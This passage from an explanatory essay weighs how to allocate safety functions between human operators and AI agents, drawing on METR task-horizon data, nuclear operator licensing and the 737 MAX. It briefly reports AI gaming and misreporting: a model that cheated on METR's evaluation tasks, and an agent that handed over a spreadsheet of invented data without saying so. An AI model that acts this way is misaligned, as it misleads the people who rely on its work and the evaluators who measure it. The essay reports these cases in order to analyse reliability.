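| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version, April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Claude Opus 4.6 fails about half the time on twelve-hour tasks and one time in five on seventy-minute tasks. Few designers would accept one failure in five for an unsupervised safety function. METR wrote in its January note that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating, either because mistakes have serious consequences or because the results are hard to check. It added that nobody can yet measure the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, because this would take about 300 very varied tasks in each band of length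 and almost no faulty ones. Extending the fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6 to 99% gives a task length of about twenty seconds, which is worthless as a measurement but shows how little a twelve-hour horizon at 50% implies about dependability.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may come partly from the shape of the curve. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that models sometimes fail very easy tasks, which flattens the curve, lengthening the 50% horizon and shortening the 80% one. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than fifteen minutes, the 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut the 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes.

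A model's horizon figure also depends on which version of the suite produced it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave that model an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the older suite. The same model's figure is now 49 minutes because METR has since enlarged the suite and corrected its fitting method.

METR has no dependable figures for the newest models. It regards any measurement above sixteen hours as unreliable, including the Mythos Preview result, and Metavert notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite are that long. In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated on some tasks. Its 50% horizon came out at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR called none of these figures robust and published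 no 80% figure. A designer who wanted to compare an operator with the best agent available in October 2026 would therefore have to take their own measurements.

### Dividing real work by comparison

Researchers still allocate work by comparing abilities, and the approach works best where the machine's abilities are fixed. In *Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025), 26 people did an abstract blending task with a robot. Each participant tried all four combinations of person or robot controlling the tool's position and its force. Participants were better at avoiding overblending when they controlled position and the robot controlled force than when the roles were reversed. They also found the work less physically demanding and less frustrating. This supports the 1951 list, which assigned the smooth and precise application of force to machines.

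The second most acceptable arrangement to participants was the one in which the robot controlled both and they only supervised. Bainbridge and Fitts, who thought supervision was a poor job for a person, were concerned with what happens over hours and years of watching, which a short experiment with 26 people can't show.

Wang and colleagues compared people and agents on sixteen office tasks, hiring three qualified freelancers for each task and running four agent set-ups once on each. The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the people's. On tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3% less time, and the two set-ups whose cost the researchers could estimate cost $0.94 and $2.39 per task, against $24.79 for a person. From these results, they proposed giving agents the steps that a program can reliably carry out and people the steps that depend on seeing. In one trial, an agent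 failed a data analysis task because it could not navigate the folders. When a person collected the files first, the agent completed the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than the person alone.

The rule is the Fitts list again, with programming in place of computing. It is sensible, but like the list it can go out of date as machines improve. The agents used models such as GPT-4o, which had been superseded several times by late 2026, and the researchers expected steps that need vision to become rarer. The finding about fabricated data may last longer, because it concerns how an agent fails. A person who can't read a bill will usually say so, but the agent delivered a finished spreadsheet without mentioning that it had invented the contents. Average success rates don't distinguish between these two failures, though the difference matters a great deal to whoever receives the work.

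Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, also considered what the people doing the work want, which the eleven statements omit. They asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks, and asked 52 AI experts how far current agents could do each one. Workers favored automating 46.1% of the tasks. Shao and colleagues then sorted the tasks by workers' wishes and agents' abilities, putting those that agents could do but workers wanted to keep in a "red light" zone. They also asked how much human involvement each task needed, and in 45.2% of occupations the most common answer was an equal partnership.

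This comes closer than most comparisons to what Fitts and colleagues wanted, since they too thought that human jobs should be interesting. But the experts agreed only moderately about what agents could do, with a score of 0.539 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The workers rated how much they would want an AI system to do a task if it could do it completely, which assumes a dependability that METR's figures give reason to doubt. Among workers who were negative about using AI, the most common concern was that they did not trust it to be accurate or reliable.

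### When nobody can tell the good cases from the bad

GPT-5's mixed record would be easy to manage if people could tell in advance which tasks it always gets right. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models mathematically what happens when they cannot. The person sees some features of each case and the machine sees others. Cases that look the same to the person form a category, and she must either hand over every case in it or keep them all. She decides by comparing the machine's expected performance on that category with her own.

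Suppose, in an invented example based on the leaking pipe, that an agent picks the wrong valve in 1% of ordinary leaks but in 30% of leaks where two alarms overlap, which make up one leak in twenty. The operator picks the wrong valve 5% of the time in both. If she can't tell the two kinds apart, she should hand over everything, because the agent's average error is 2.45%. If she could tell them apart and kept the overlapping alarms for herself, the error would fall to 1.2%. Allocating the function by overall ability would give all of it to the agent and miss about a third of the possible reduction from the operator's 5%.

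Greenwood and colleagues also show that the machine that performs best alone may not be the best one to delegate to, because performance matters only in the categories that people hand over. The difference can be arbitrarily large. If travellers never let an agent book business trips, its designer should make it better at booking holidays, even if that makes it worse at booking business trips. Finding the best design is computationally intractable in general, although they found efficient methods for several broad classes of problem. Their model assumes that the person knows the machine's average performance in each category, which may not be true of an agent whose developer replaces it every few months.

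### How long a comparison lasts

*The Tortoise and the (Soft)ware*, a review of a hundred years of research on human performance, found that people's capacity to process information has stayed roughly fixed while digital components have improved rapidly. According to Metavert, METR currently estimates that the 50% horizon doubles about every 129 days. At that rate, it would be about seven times longer after a year, and control rooms take much longer than a year to design.

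Despite the trend, a new model may not be better at a given job. GPT-5.4 came out after GPT-5.2 but had a shorter 80% horizon, although the intervals overlap so much that the two may be equally good. A plant owner who replaces one model with another therefore can't assume that the replacement is better or that an earlier comparison still holds.

A comparison can still guide allocation if designers make it for one function and one version of the agent, at the success rate the function needs, and repeat it whenever the version changes. This is more practical than it would have been in 1951, because running an agent through another thousand simulated leaks is easy compared with testing a crew again. But designers cannot move the function back and forth as the results change. Operators who stop isolating pipes will lose the skill, as Bainbridge warned, and if a later version of the agent is worse,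 there may be no practised operator to take over. Designers should therefore require much stronger evidence before handing a function over completely than before letting an agent help with it.

Some reasons for allocating a function to a person or a machine do not depend on the model. A model update does not change the consequences of closing the wrong valve or the time an operator has to check a recommendation. An agent that is right four times in five may still be useful if she can check its recommendation against the sensor readings in a minute, but if she can't, it should not have the function, even if it is better than she is on average.

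## How is a safety requirement checked once it is given to a person?

Suppose the designers of the plant with the leaking pipe decide that an operator will isolate the leak. They still have to show that this will be done within ten minutes of the alarm. They could test an automatic valve on a bench, but they don't know which operator will be on shift when the pipe leaks. They therefore check whether the people who might be on duty can do the task in time with the alarm, panel, procedure and number of colleagues they will have.

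An engineer rejects a valve that closes too slowly, but a plant can reorganise the work when a crew is too slow. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), which covers work that operators do by hand outside the control room during a fire, lets the plant choose a shorter route, store tools where the crew will need them or add staff, and then run the trial again. If that doesn't work, the plant must protect the reactor some other way, for instance with a fire-resistant wall. Examiners check separately whether each operator is competent before granting a licence.

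### Time available and time needed

Engineers set the ten-minute limit by calculating how fast the liquid would spread and when it would reach something dangerous, such as a hot surface. They then list what the operator has to do after the alarm and estimate how long each step takes. The figures here are invented.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Notice the alarm and open the procedure | 1 |
| Compare flow readings to confirm which pipe is leaking | 2 |
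| Find the valve on the panel and command it to close | 0.5 |
| Wait for the valve to close | 0.5 |
| Check that the flow has stopped | 1 |
| Total | 5 |

O'Hara and colleagues ask reactor designers to break down the time needed for each of the human actions that matter most to safety, including the time to diagnose the problem. The planned steps may use only alarms and controls that would still work during the event, so if a leak could short out a panel, the designers cannot count on that panel. They also have to limit bias in any times that come from expert judgment, and to state a time margin and justify its size.

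If the panel is out of action, a colleague has to walk to the valve and turn it by hand, which brings the total to nine minutes. The NRC would call this action feasible because people can do it within the time available, even if they succeed in only one of three attempts. The action is reliable only if different crews can also repeat it with a high success rate under somewhat varying conditions. A locked door or a stiff handwheel, both examples the NRC gives, would use up the one minute of margin.

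The size of an adequate margin is mostly a matter of opinion. In 2004 the NRC asked six experts to estimate how much longer certain actions would take in a real fire than in a practice run. In one example, a crew had to realise that the fire had opened a relief valve and then pull fuses to close it, which took 4.5 minutes in the practice run. Five experts multiplied that time by between 2.1 and 2.9, and the sixth by 6.6, though they had to hurry at the end of a two-day meeting. At a second meeting they argued that the practice run should include the worst reasonable conditions. For example, operators should wear breathing apparatus if they might need it and start as far away as they reasonably could be. The plant also shouldn't pick its most recently trained crew and let it prepare. With those conditions included, the exercise suggested that doubling the measured time would be enough. By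 that standard, the five-minute job at the panel just passes and the nine-minute walk fails badly.

The NRC lets each plant justify its own margin and offers the experts' reasoning for the factor of two as an illustration, not a rule. This is sensible because the number came from six people, but it leaves the NRC's reviewers to judge each case.

### A person in place of a wall

Plants had a strong reason to want credit for these actions. American fire rules for reactors licensed before 1979 require plants to protect one set of shutdown equipment from any single fire. A plant can, for example, put a three-hour fire barrier between the redundant sets, or a one-hour barrier together with detectors and automatic sprinklers. In the early 1990s, problems emerged in the testing of a barrier material called Thermo-Lag, which did not last as long as required. Many plants came to rely on operators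 going out into the plant to work equipment by hand, a function the rules had assigned to barriers and sprinklers.

The NRC (2005) proposed adding acceptance criteria for such manual actions to its regulations and called the criteria "realistically conservative". NIRS, an American anti-nuclear group, opposed the change, pointing out that the NRC had received more than 400 comments on an earlier version, most of them against letting plants substitute manual actions for physical fire protection. The NRC dropped the rule but kept the criteria as guidance for its staff, who decide on exemptions one plant at a time. In 2011, for example, the NRC's *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station, Unit Nos. 2 and 3* granted an exemption to a plant in Pennsylvania.

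NIRS was right that the two kinds of protection are unequal, because a wall works without anyone having to notice the fire, find the procedure or be on shift. O'Hara and colleagues similarly warn that changes to existing plants should not rely too much on programmes such as training to make up for weaknesses in the design. But the NRC's criteria exclude a good deal. Plants generally get no credit for manual actions in places exposed to the fire, and nobody may fight the fire and carry out manual actions at the same time.

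### Trials with real crews

An estimate of five minutes still has to be tested. Before accepting a control room design, the NRC expects the applicant to run simulator trials with complete crews, including tests of the safety analysis's assumptions about important human actions. O'Hara and colleagues describe in detail how to keep designers from biasing the trials in favor of their own design.

People who had no part in the design have to run the trials. The simulator must match the real control room closely, including its lighting, noise and data delays. The participants should be licensed operators of varied age and experience, not instructors or engineers. The applicant may not select crews for their skill or use people who took part in earlier tests. Participants get the same training as ordinary operators, with no extra training for the particular scenarios. The trials cover both the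 usual shift size and the smallest permitted.

The testers decide in advance which measurements determine whether the design passes and which only help explain the results. For the pipe, the pass mark would be isolating it within ten minutes. Measures of the operator's workload and understanding of the situation would help explain a slow time. If a crew misses a pass mark, the applicant has to resolve the problem before the NRC accepts the design.

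Even a careful trial differs from a real event. Participants know they are being watched and may want to excel. O'Hara and colleagues therefore ask for a margin of error when interpreting the results, because real performance may vary more. They also mention that a simulator lacks the conflicts between production and safety that operators face at work. In a trial, an operator can close the valve without having to explain a lost day's output to the plant manager.

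Nuclear applicants usually have few crews to test. That makes it important to know how much a short run of successes can show.

### What a run without failures shows

Suppose that each trial is independent of the others and that the true chance of success is R. The chance that n trials all succeed is then R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. If this number is 0.05 or less, a success rate of R or lower would produce an unbroken run at most once in twenty tries. Engineers then say that they have shown a success rate of R with 95% confidence. Solving for n gives

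n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(R)

which is close to 3 / (1 − R) when R is near 1.

| Success rate to show | Trials needed, all successful |
|---|---|
| 85% | 19 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

If six crews all isolate the pipe in time, the trial shows, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is at least about 61%. The margin therefore matters a great deal. Six crews that each finish in five minutes give much better evidence than six that finish in nine and a half, although the number of successes is the same. Repeating the trial with the same crews would not help much, because they would know what was coming, and a hundred runs by one crew provide little evidence about the others. The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent, whose trials also have to be independent and resemble real leaks.

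Car makers use this calculation openly in their standard ISO 26262, *Road vehicles: Functional safety* (2018), which covers hazards that arise when a car's electronics fail, such as brakes that engage by themselves. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and whether the driver or others nearby could control it. The ratings combine into an integrity level from A to D, with D bringing the strictest requirements for the electronics. The table shows the controllability classes and the level each gives when the injuries could be fatal and the situation is very common.

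| Class | People who can usually avoid harm | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| C0, controllable in general | practically all | none |
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% or more | C |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | fewer than 90% | D |

Each step up in what drivers can handle lowers the demands on the electronics by one level, so controllability is a form of credit for human action. The standard also assumes that the driver is fit to drive, holds a licence and obeys the law, so the credit depends partly on these assumptions being assured in another way.

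To support controllability class C2, ISO 26262 uses a trial from the European *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS*. RESPONSE 3, a consortium of car makers, suppliers and researchers, wrote the code in the 2000s for driver assistance systems. If all 20 drivers in the trial cope with the fault, the result counts as evidence, with 95% confidence, that at least 85% of drivers could control it. If only 85% could, the chance of all 20 succeeding would be 0.85 to the power 20, or about 0.039. The trial needs 20 different drivers because the fault can surprise each driver only once.

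Class C2 calls for 90%, but 20 successes show only about 86%. It would take 29 to show 90%. ISO 26262 accepts the smaller trial as adequate evidence for C2, probably because tests with surprised drivers are slow and expensive, and engineers have other evidence too. One failure among the 20 would lower the 86% to 78%. For C1, engineers would need 299 drivers without a failure. According to the standard, such a test would take a very large number of people, so engineers rely largely on expert judgment for C1.

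### Human error probabilities

Analysts who study the risk of a whole plant need to know how often the operator will fail. They cannot learn this from a handful of trials, so they estimate it with human reliability analysis. The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1983) set out in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* for the NRC.

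An analyst using THERP divides the task into steps, much as in the timing table, and looks up a nominal probability of error for each. The analyst then adjusts these for conditions such as stress and inexperience, allows for the chance that somebody will catch the error, and combines the results in a tree of possible outcomes. The handbook gives a probability of 0.001 both for picking the wrong control from a clearly grouped and labelled set and for skipping an item on a short checklist that the operator ticks off.

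Diagnosis is much more likely to fail, and the chance of failure depends on the time available. In the handbook, a control-room crew has a one-in-ten chance of failing to diagnose a single abnormal event within ten minutes, one in a hundred within twenty, and one in a thousand within thirty. In the leaking-pipe example, the operator has about eight minutes to work out what is happening, since the remaining steps take two. The chance of failure is therefore a little higher than one in ten, and the other steps add little to it. An earlier alarm would reduce the risk far more than better labels would.

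O'Hara and colleagues suggest an independent check of the actions most important to risk, but a second person helps less if their judgment depends on the first person's. Suppose an operator makes a wrong diagnosis one time in ten, and a supervisor working alone would miss the error one time in ten. If both look at the same screen and the supervisor trusts the operator, an analyst using THERP would treat them as highly dependent and replace the supervisor's 0.1 with (1 + 0.1) / 2, or 0.55. The chance that both are wrong is then 0.055, compared with 0.01 if they were independent.

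These figures are very uncertain. The handbook gives each probability an error factor, and the analyst multiplies and divides by it to get upper and lower bounds. For the ten-minute diagnosis the factor is ten, so the one-in-ten estimate ranges from one in a hundred to certain failure. The analyst's choices can matter even more. An analyst who treats the leak as a familiar response to a single alarm, rather than a diagnosis, would start from about one in ten thousand. In *The Validation of Three Human Reliability Quantification Techniques*, Kirwan and colleagues (1997) asked 30 assessors to estimate error rates for tasks whose true rates the researchers knew. Each assessor used THERP or one of two other methods, and about 72% of the estimates fell within a factor of ten of the truth. This is accurate enough to rank the dangerous tasks in a plant, but too rough to prove that one of them is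 safe.

When a plant wants credit for a new or changed human action, the NRC's *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* (2007) gives reviewers a way to judge the action's importance without knowing its true error rate. To decide how closely to examine the action, they assume that the operator always fails and calculate how much the plant's risk would rise. If the estimated frequency of core damage would rise from once in 100,000 years to once in 20,000, for instance, the action matters a great deal. Reviewers also consider how much the action contributes to the plant's total risk, and factors that the risk model leaves out, before placing it in a high, medium or low risk group. Actions in the high group get a detailed review of staffing, displays, procedures, training and trials, while those in the low group get little or none. *Important Human Actions for Advanced Reactors*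 (2025) still relies on this document for newer reactor designs, and the NRC still listed it on its website in August 2026.

I think this is the best idea in the nuclear guidance, because engineers can calculate fairly well what happens when an operator fails, even though nobody can say precisely how often that will happen.

### The ceiling on credit

Engineers at chemical plants and refineries deal with the uncertainty more bluntly, by limiting how much risk reduction they credit to an operator. They often use layers of protection analysis, which the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, described in a 2001 book, *Layer of Protection Analysis*. They multiply how often something goes wrong by the chance that each protective layer fails. The book assigns a failure probability of 0.1 to an operator who has at least ten minutes to take a simple, well-documented action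 after a clear signal. It generally uses the same figure even when the operator has forty minutes.

Suppose a pipe leaks once in ten years, and one leak in ten would ignite with somebody nearby. If the operator fails one time in ten, the plant can expect a serious accident once in 1,000 years. If the company's target is once in 100,000 years, it needs another layer that fails no more than one time in 100, such as a well-designed automatic valve. If the analyst could assume that a good operator fails only one time in 1,000, the operator alone would meet the target and the company would not buy the valve. The ceiling on the operator's assumed reliability rules this out, so the company has to buy equipment that it can test.

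The international standard for safety systems in the process industries, IEC 61511 (2016), has a limit with much the same effect. It lets engineers claim no more than a tenfold reduction in risk for a protection layer that depends on the plant's ordinary control system, and most alarms come from that system. A guide to alarm systems from EEMUA, a British association of equipment users, allows somewhat more for specially designed alarms but advises against claiming a failure rate below one in a hundred for any operator action, however simple.

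A ceiling of 0.1 is unfair to some operators, who surely do better on simple tasks, but most plants couldn't prove a better figure. It takes 29 successes in a row to show a failure rate of one in ten and 299 to show one in a hundred.

Engineers may also multiply the layers' probabilities only if the layers are independent. An operator whose mistake caused the leak gets no credit for correcting it. An operator who responds to two alarms doesn't count as two layers, and if the sensor that raises the alarm is the part that failed, the operator's response doesn't count either.

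### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and on both, a faulty reading of the wing's angle to the airflow activated software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in certain manoeuvres. MCAS compensated by moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It took its reading from one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Boeing gave the pilots the job of coping with a false activation. Its safety assessment assumed that they would notice the movement, counter it with the control column and its trim switches, and if necessary turn off the stabiliser's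 motor, as an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser required.

On that assumption, Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". American certification rules do not let a single failure cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor. The credit Boeing gave to pilots therefore removed a requirement from the machine, much as a favourable controllability class does in a car.

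*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) found that Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement. A false sensor reading also shakes the control column to warn of a stall and brings up messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The accident crews had to pick out the stabiliser problem among these warnings. In process safety terms, the pilots were not an independent layer, because the sensor failure that caused the stabiliser problem also made that problem harder to diagnose.

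Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, reported in 2019 that Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and that its repeated activations, which could resume seconds after a pilot's correction, made the task harder than Boeing had assumed. The Lion Air captain countered the system more than twenty times before handing control to the first officer, who corrected it less. A different crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft a day earlier with the help of a third pilot in the cockpit, so the action was feasible in the NRC's sense but not reliable.

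The Ethiopian crew did switch off the stabiliser motor, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the motor came back on and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing had earlier evidence against its assumption. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a 2012 simulator session and called the result catastrophic. Regulators' guidance assumed about four seconds. One slow pilot doesn't show how often others would be slow, but a failure in a small trial should have led to a larger trial.

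The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the allocation. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once for each event, and can never push harder than a pilot can counter with the column alone. Pilots also have to train for it in a simulator. In December 2020 Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, and to describe it in the pilots' manuals. Congress also directed the FAA to require that safety assessments of significant design changes use realistic pilot response times.

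Before the aircraft returned to service, regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union tried the revised training on airline pilots with varying levels of experience. This was much closer to how the NRC wants reactor crews chosen than Boeing's original approach, which relied on test pilots.

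## How are reactor operators and airline pilots assured?

Regulators and employers check each individual, starting before training and continuing for as long as the person does the job, because trials with sample crews don't show whether a particular operator can isolate a leaking pipe in time.

The NRC licenses everyone who works the controls of an American power reactor. An operator may handle the controls, and a senior operator may also direct other operators. The rules for existing plants are in Part 55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Examiners set and mark the licensing tests according to an NRC manual, *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (NUREG-1021).

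### From application to licence

For someone to apply for a reactor operator's licence, the plant must certify that it needs another operator and that the applicant has finished its training, so the employer does most of the selecting. Many American utilities start with an aptitude test in reading, mathematics and mechanical concepts.

Before letting a new employee into its protected area without an escort, the plant confirms the person's identity and work history, looks for a criminal record, arranges a psychological assessment, and tests for drugs and alcohol. These checks cover a risk that exams would miss, because someone who wanted to damage the reactor could still do well in an exam.

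A physician then looks for conditions that might cause an error or a sudden collapse at the controls. The NRC can still license an applicant who has one, but it can require corrective lenses, for example, or forbid the operator to work without another licensed person present.

Plants must base their training on an analysis of the job, a method called a systems approach to training. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* sets out the method's five elements for new reactors. Training staff analyse the job, derive learning objectives from the analysis, design and teach a course that meets them, test whether trainees have mastered them, and revise the course based on how graduates perform at work.

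At the plant with the leaking pipe, the analysts would list what the operator has to do after the alarm. One objective might be to identify the leaking pipe from the flow readings within two minutes. If supervisors later noticed that operators on shift were slow to do this, the training staff would change the course. If the designers had installed an automatic valve instead, the trainees would learn to check that it had closed and to recognise a false alarm. Designers who allocate functions therefore indirectly decide what operators learn and what examiners ask. Analysts can't write an objective for a task that nobody listed, so any gaps in the job analysis will carry over to the course.

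After training, applicants take the NRC's exam. The written part has 75 multiple-choice questions, with 25 more for senior operators, and the pass mark is 80%. Examiners can't ask about everything an operator should know, so they sample topics, giving more weight to those that matter most to safety. With only 75 questions, luck plays some part. An applicant who could answer 75% of all the possible questions would pass about one time in five, and one who could answer 85% would fail roughly one time in ten.

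The operating test assesses skills that a written exam can't, such as diagnosing a fault while alarms are sounding. Applicants work through simulated emergencies as a crew, but examiners grade each person separately on diagnosis, use of procedures, handling of the controls and communication. In a walk-through, each applicant also carries out or talks through single tasks. Examiners choose the content partly from the plant's job analysis and partly from other documents. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operating tests* lists reports of past events at reactors among these documents.

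A reactor operator's licence covers only the plant it names. An operator who moves to another reactor has to qualify again, though the NRC can waive parts of the exam for someone with recent experience at a comparable plant. An owner can install the same model of valve in two plants without testing the design twice, but much of an operator's skill is knowledge of one particular plant.

### Keeping the licence

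A licence lasts six years, or less if the operator leaves the company or the plant no longer needs them. Operators must have a medical exam every two years and tell the NRC of any felony conviction within 30 days. They must not drink alcohol in the protected area or use illegal drugs.

Skills fade, as Bainbridge warned, so Part 55 requires practice as well as tests. An operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. One who falls short must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision, including a complete tour of the plant, before going back to the controls. Operators also go through a repeating requalification programme that lasts up to two years. It includes a written exam, a yearly operating test, and control manipulations, some done yearly and the rest every two years. An operator who fails comes off licensed duties, retrains and takes the test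 again.

These tests can't show whether an operator is sober or rested on a given night. Plants therefore limit working hours, generally to 16 in any 24 and 72 in any seven days, and train supervisors to notice odd behaviour. They also carry out random drug and alcohol tests, at least one a year for every two workers. Because a random draw picks some people more than once, about six in ten go a whole year without a test, so the programme works largely by deterrence. In June 2026 the NRC proposed loosening these rules by lowering the rate of random drug testing, allowing remote fitness assessments and varying fatigue management according to risk.

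The NRC can suspend or revoke a licence if, for example, the operator lied in the application or broke the rules. The plant can act much faster by taking the operator off shift. At renewal, the NRC relies on the medical report, the requalification record, and the plant's statement that the operator has worked competently and safely. The operator doesn't retake the NRC's original exam.

### What Three Mile Island changed

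The operators on duty at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979 held NRC licences. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, but a panel light suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only the signal sent to the valve. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the water level in one vessel appeared to be rising. The operators thought the system had too much water and cut the pumps back, and about half the reactor core melted.

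The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that the plant's training had met the NRC's standards. It also found that an applicant could fail the emergency procedures part of the exam and still pass on the average score. The operators' training simulator could not show the water level rising while the pressure fell, which is what they faced in the accident. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had misread a similar failure eighteen months earlier, but the warning had not reached the crews at Three Mile Island.

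The NRC raised the pass mark for the operators' exam from 70% to 80% and set a minimum score for each section, so candidates who knew too little about emergencies could no longer make up for it in other sections. It also made the simulator part of the test. It required plants to have a shift technical advisor, someone with engineering training who can assess an accident without having to run the panel. Plants must still train these advisors by the systems approach. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which began accrediting training programmes. Plants rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, before they knew the cause.

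Plants also had to install instruments that showed whether a relief valve was actually open. Because regulators improved both the operators and the control panels at the same time, nobody can say how much of the later safety record is due to better exams.

### Airline pilots

The system for airline pilots is similar, with more frequent checks. A captain needs a first-class medical certificate, which lasts a year for pilots under 40 and six months for those 40 and over. The certificate is mainly meant to prevent illness in flight, and the second pilot is there in case a pilot falls ill anyway.

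Pilots also need flying experience. US airlines must normally hire pilots with at least 1,500 flying hours, a minimum Congress set in 2010 after a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, killing 50 people. Both Colgan pilots had more than that, so the rule would not have barred either of them from the flight. The captain had failed several flight tests and had not told the airline about all of them. Congress also ordered a database of pilots' records that airlines must consult before hiring, which seems a better response to this crash.

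Airline pilots hold a type rating, which qualifies them to fly one type of aircraft, much as a reactor operator's licence covers a single plant. They usually earn it in a simulator. Captains return to the simulator about every six months, and at least once a year they take a proficiency check that includes emergencies most pilots never meet in service, such as an engine failure on take-off. Once a year a check pilot also rides along on an ordinary flight to see whether the captain follows procedures when nothing is going wrong. However, captains know that the check pilot is watching, so they have good reason to follow procedures that day.

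### How well the checks predict performance

Psychologists measure the validity of a hiring test as the correlation between people's scores and their later performance at work, usually as rated by a supervisor. A correlation of 0 means the score does not predict performance, and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of this research. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gave lower estimates.

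| Method | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The dispute is mostly about a statistical correction. Researchers can rate the work of only those people who were hired. If an employer hired only high scorers, their scores hardly differ, and the test looks less useful than it would across all applicants. Schmidt and Hunter therefore corrected their estimates upward. Sackett and colleagues argued that the correction was too large, because in many of the studies companies had given the test to existing employees they had hired without it. Their argument is convincing, though it leaves the true values uncertain.

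The difference matters for a plant that wants to rely on selection. Suppose a plant hires the top tenth of applicants on a mental ability test, and that scores and performance both follow a normal distribution. If the validity is 0.51, about one hire in six will perform worse than the average applicant would have. If it is 0.31, between one in four and one in three will. The test is useful on either estimate, but it can't replace training and licensing. These studies also cover ordinary performance in all kinds of jobs, so they may not show who will cope with a rare emergency.

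The same problem makes it hard to judge the licensing exam. Applicants who fail don't run reactors, so nobody can see how they would have done. Pass rates don't help much either, because plants usually give applicants a practice exam first and hold back the weak ones. Most applicants pass, but that could be due to good training, careful screening or easy questions.

The NRC learns more about a plant's training from failures in requalification. Its inspectors have used a failure rate of about 20% as the threshold for questioning a plant's programme. But a plant may have only six crews, so one failure is below the threshold and two are above it. If each crew had a 10% chance of failing the simulator test, two or more would fail in about one year in nine. If training were so poor that each had a 30% chance, the plant would still stay below the threshold in about four years out of ten. The annual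 result alone is too noisy to show much, so inspectors also have to watch the tests and read the records.

The best evidence on how qualified people behave comes from the Line Operations Safety Audit, which researchers at the University of Texas developed with airlines in the 1990s. Trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and record no crew names, and the airline agrees not to punish anyone for what the observers see. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) draws on more than 4,500 such flights. Crews made at least one error on about 80% of them, and about a quarter of the errors led to another error or to an unwanted state, such as flying at the wrong height or speed. About one flight in twenty had an unstable approach, which airlines generally tell crews to abandon, but nearly all of those crews landed anyway.

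All these pilots had presumably passed their medicals and proficiency checks. In *On Error Management* (2000), an earlier analysis of audit data, Robert Helmreich, who led the Texas group, reported that more than half the errors were deliberate departures from rules or procedures. Only about 2% of these had consequences. Errors that came from a lack of knowledge or skill were uncommon, but about two-thirds of them had consequences. Exams and simulator checks test knowledge and skill, so the rarity of these errors is some evidence that the checks work, although there are no unlicensed airline crews to compare against. The checks do much less to prevent deliberate departures from rules.

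### Plants that need less from their operators

If a plant depends less on its operators, its regulator has less reason to examine them closely. The NRC has written this principle into Part 53, a new licensing framework for commercial reactors. The rule became final in March 2026, more than a year before Congress's deadline, and took effect on 29 April. Developers can still apply under the older rules.

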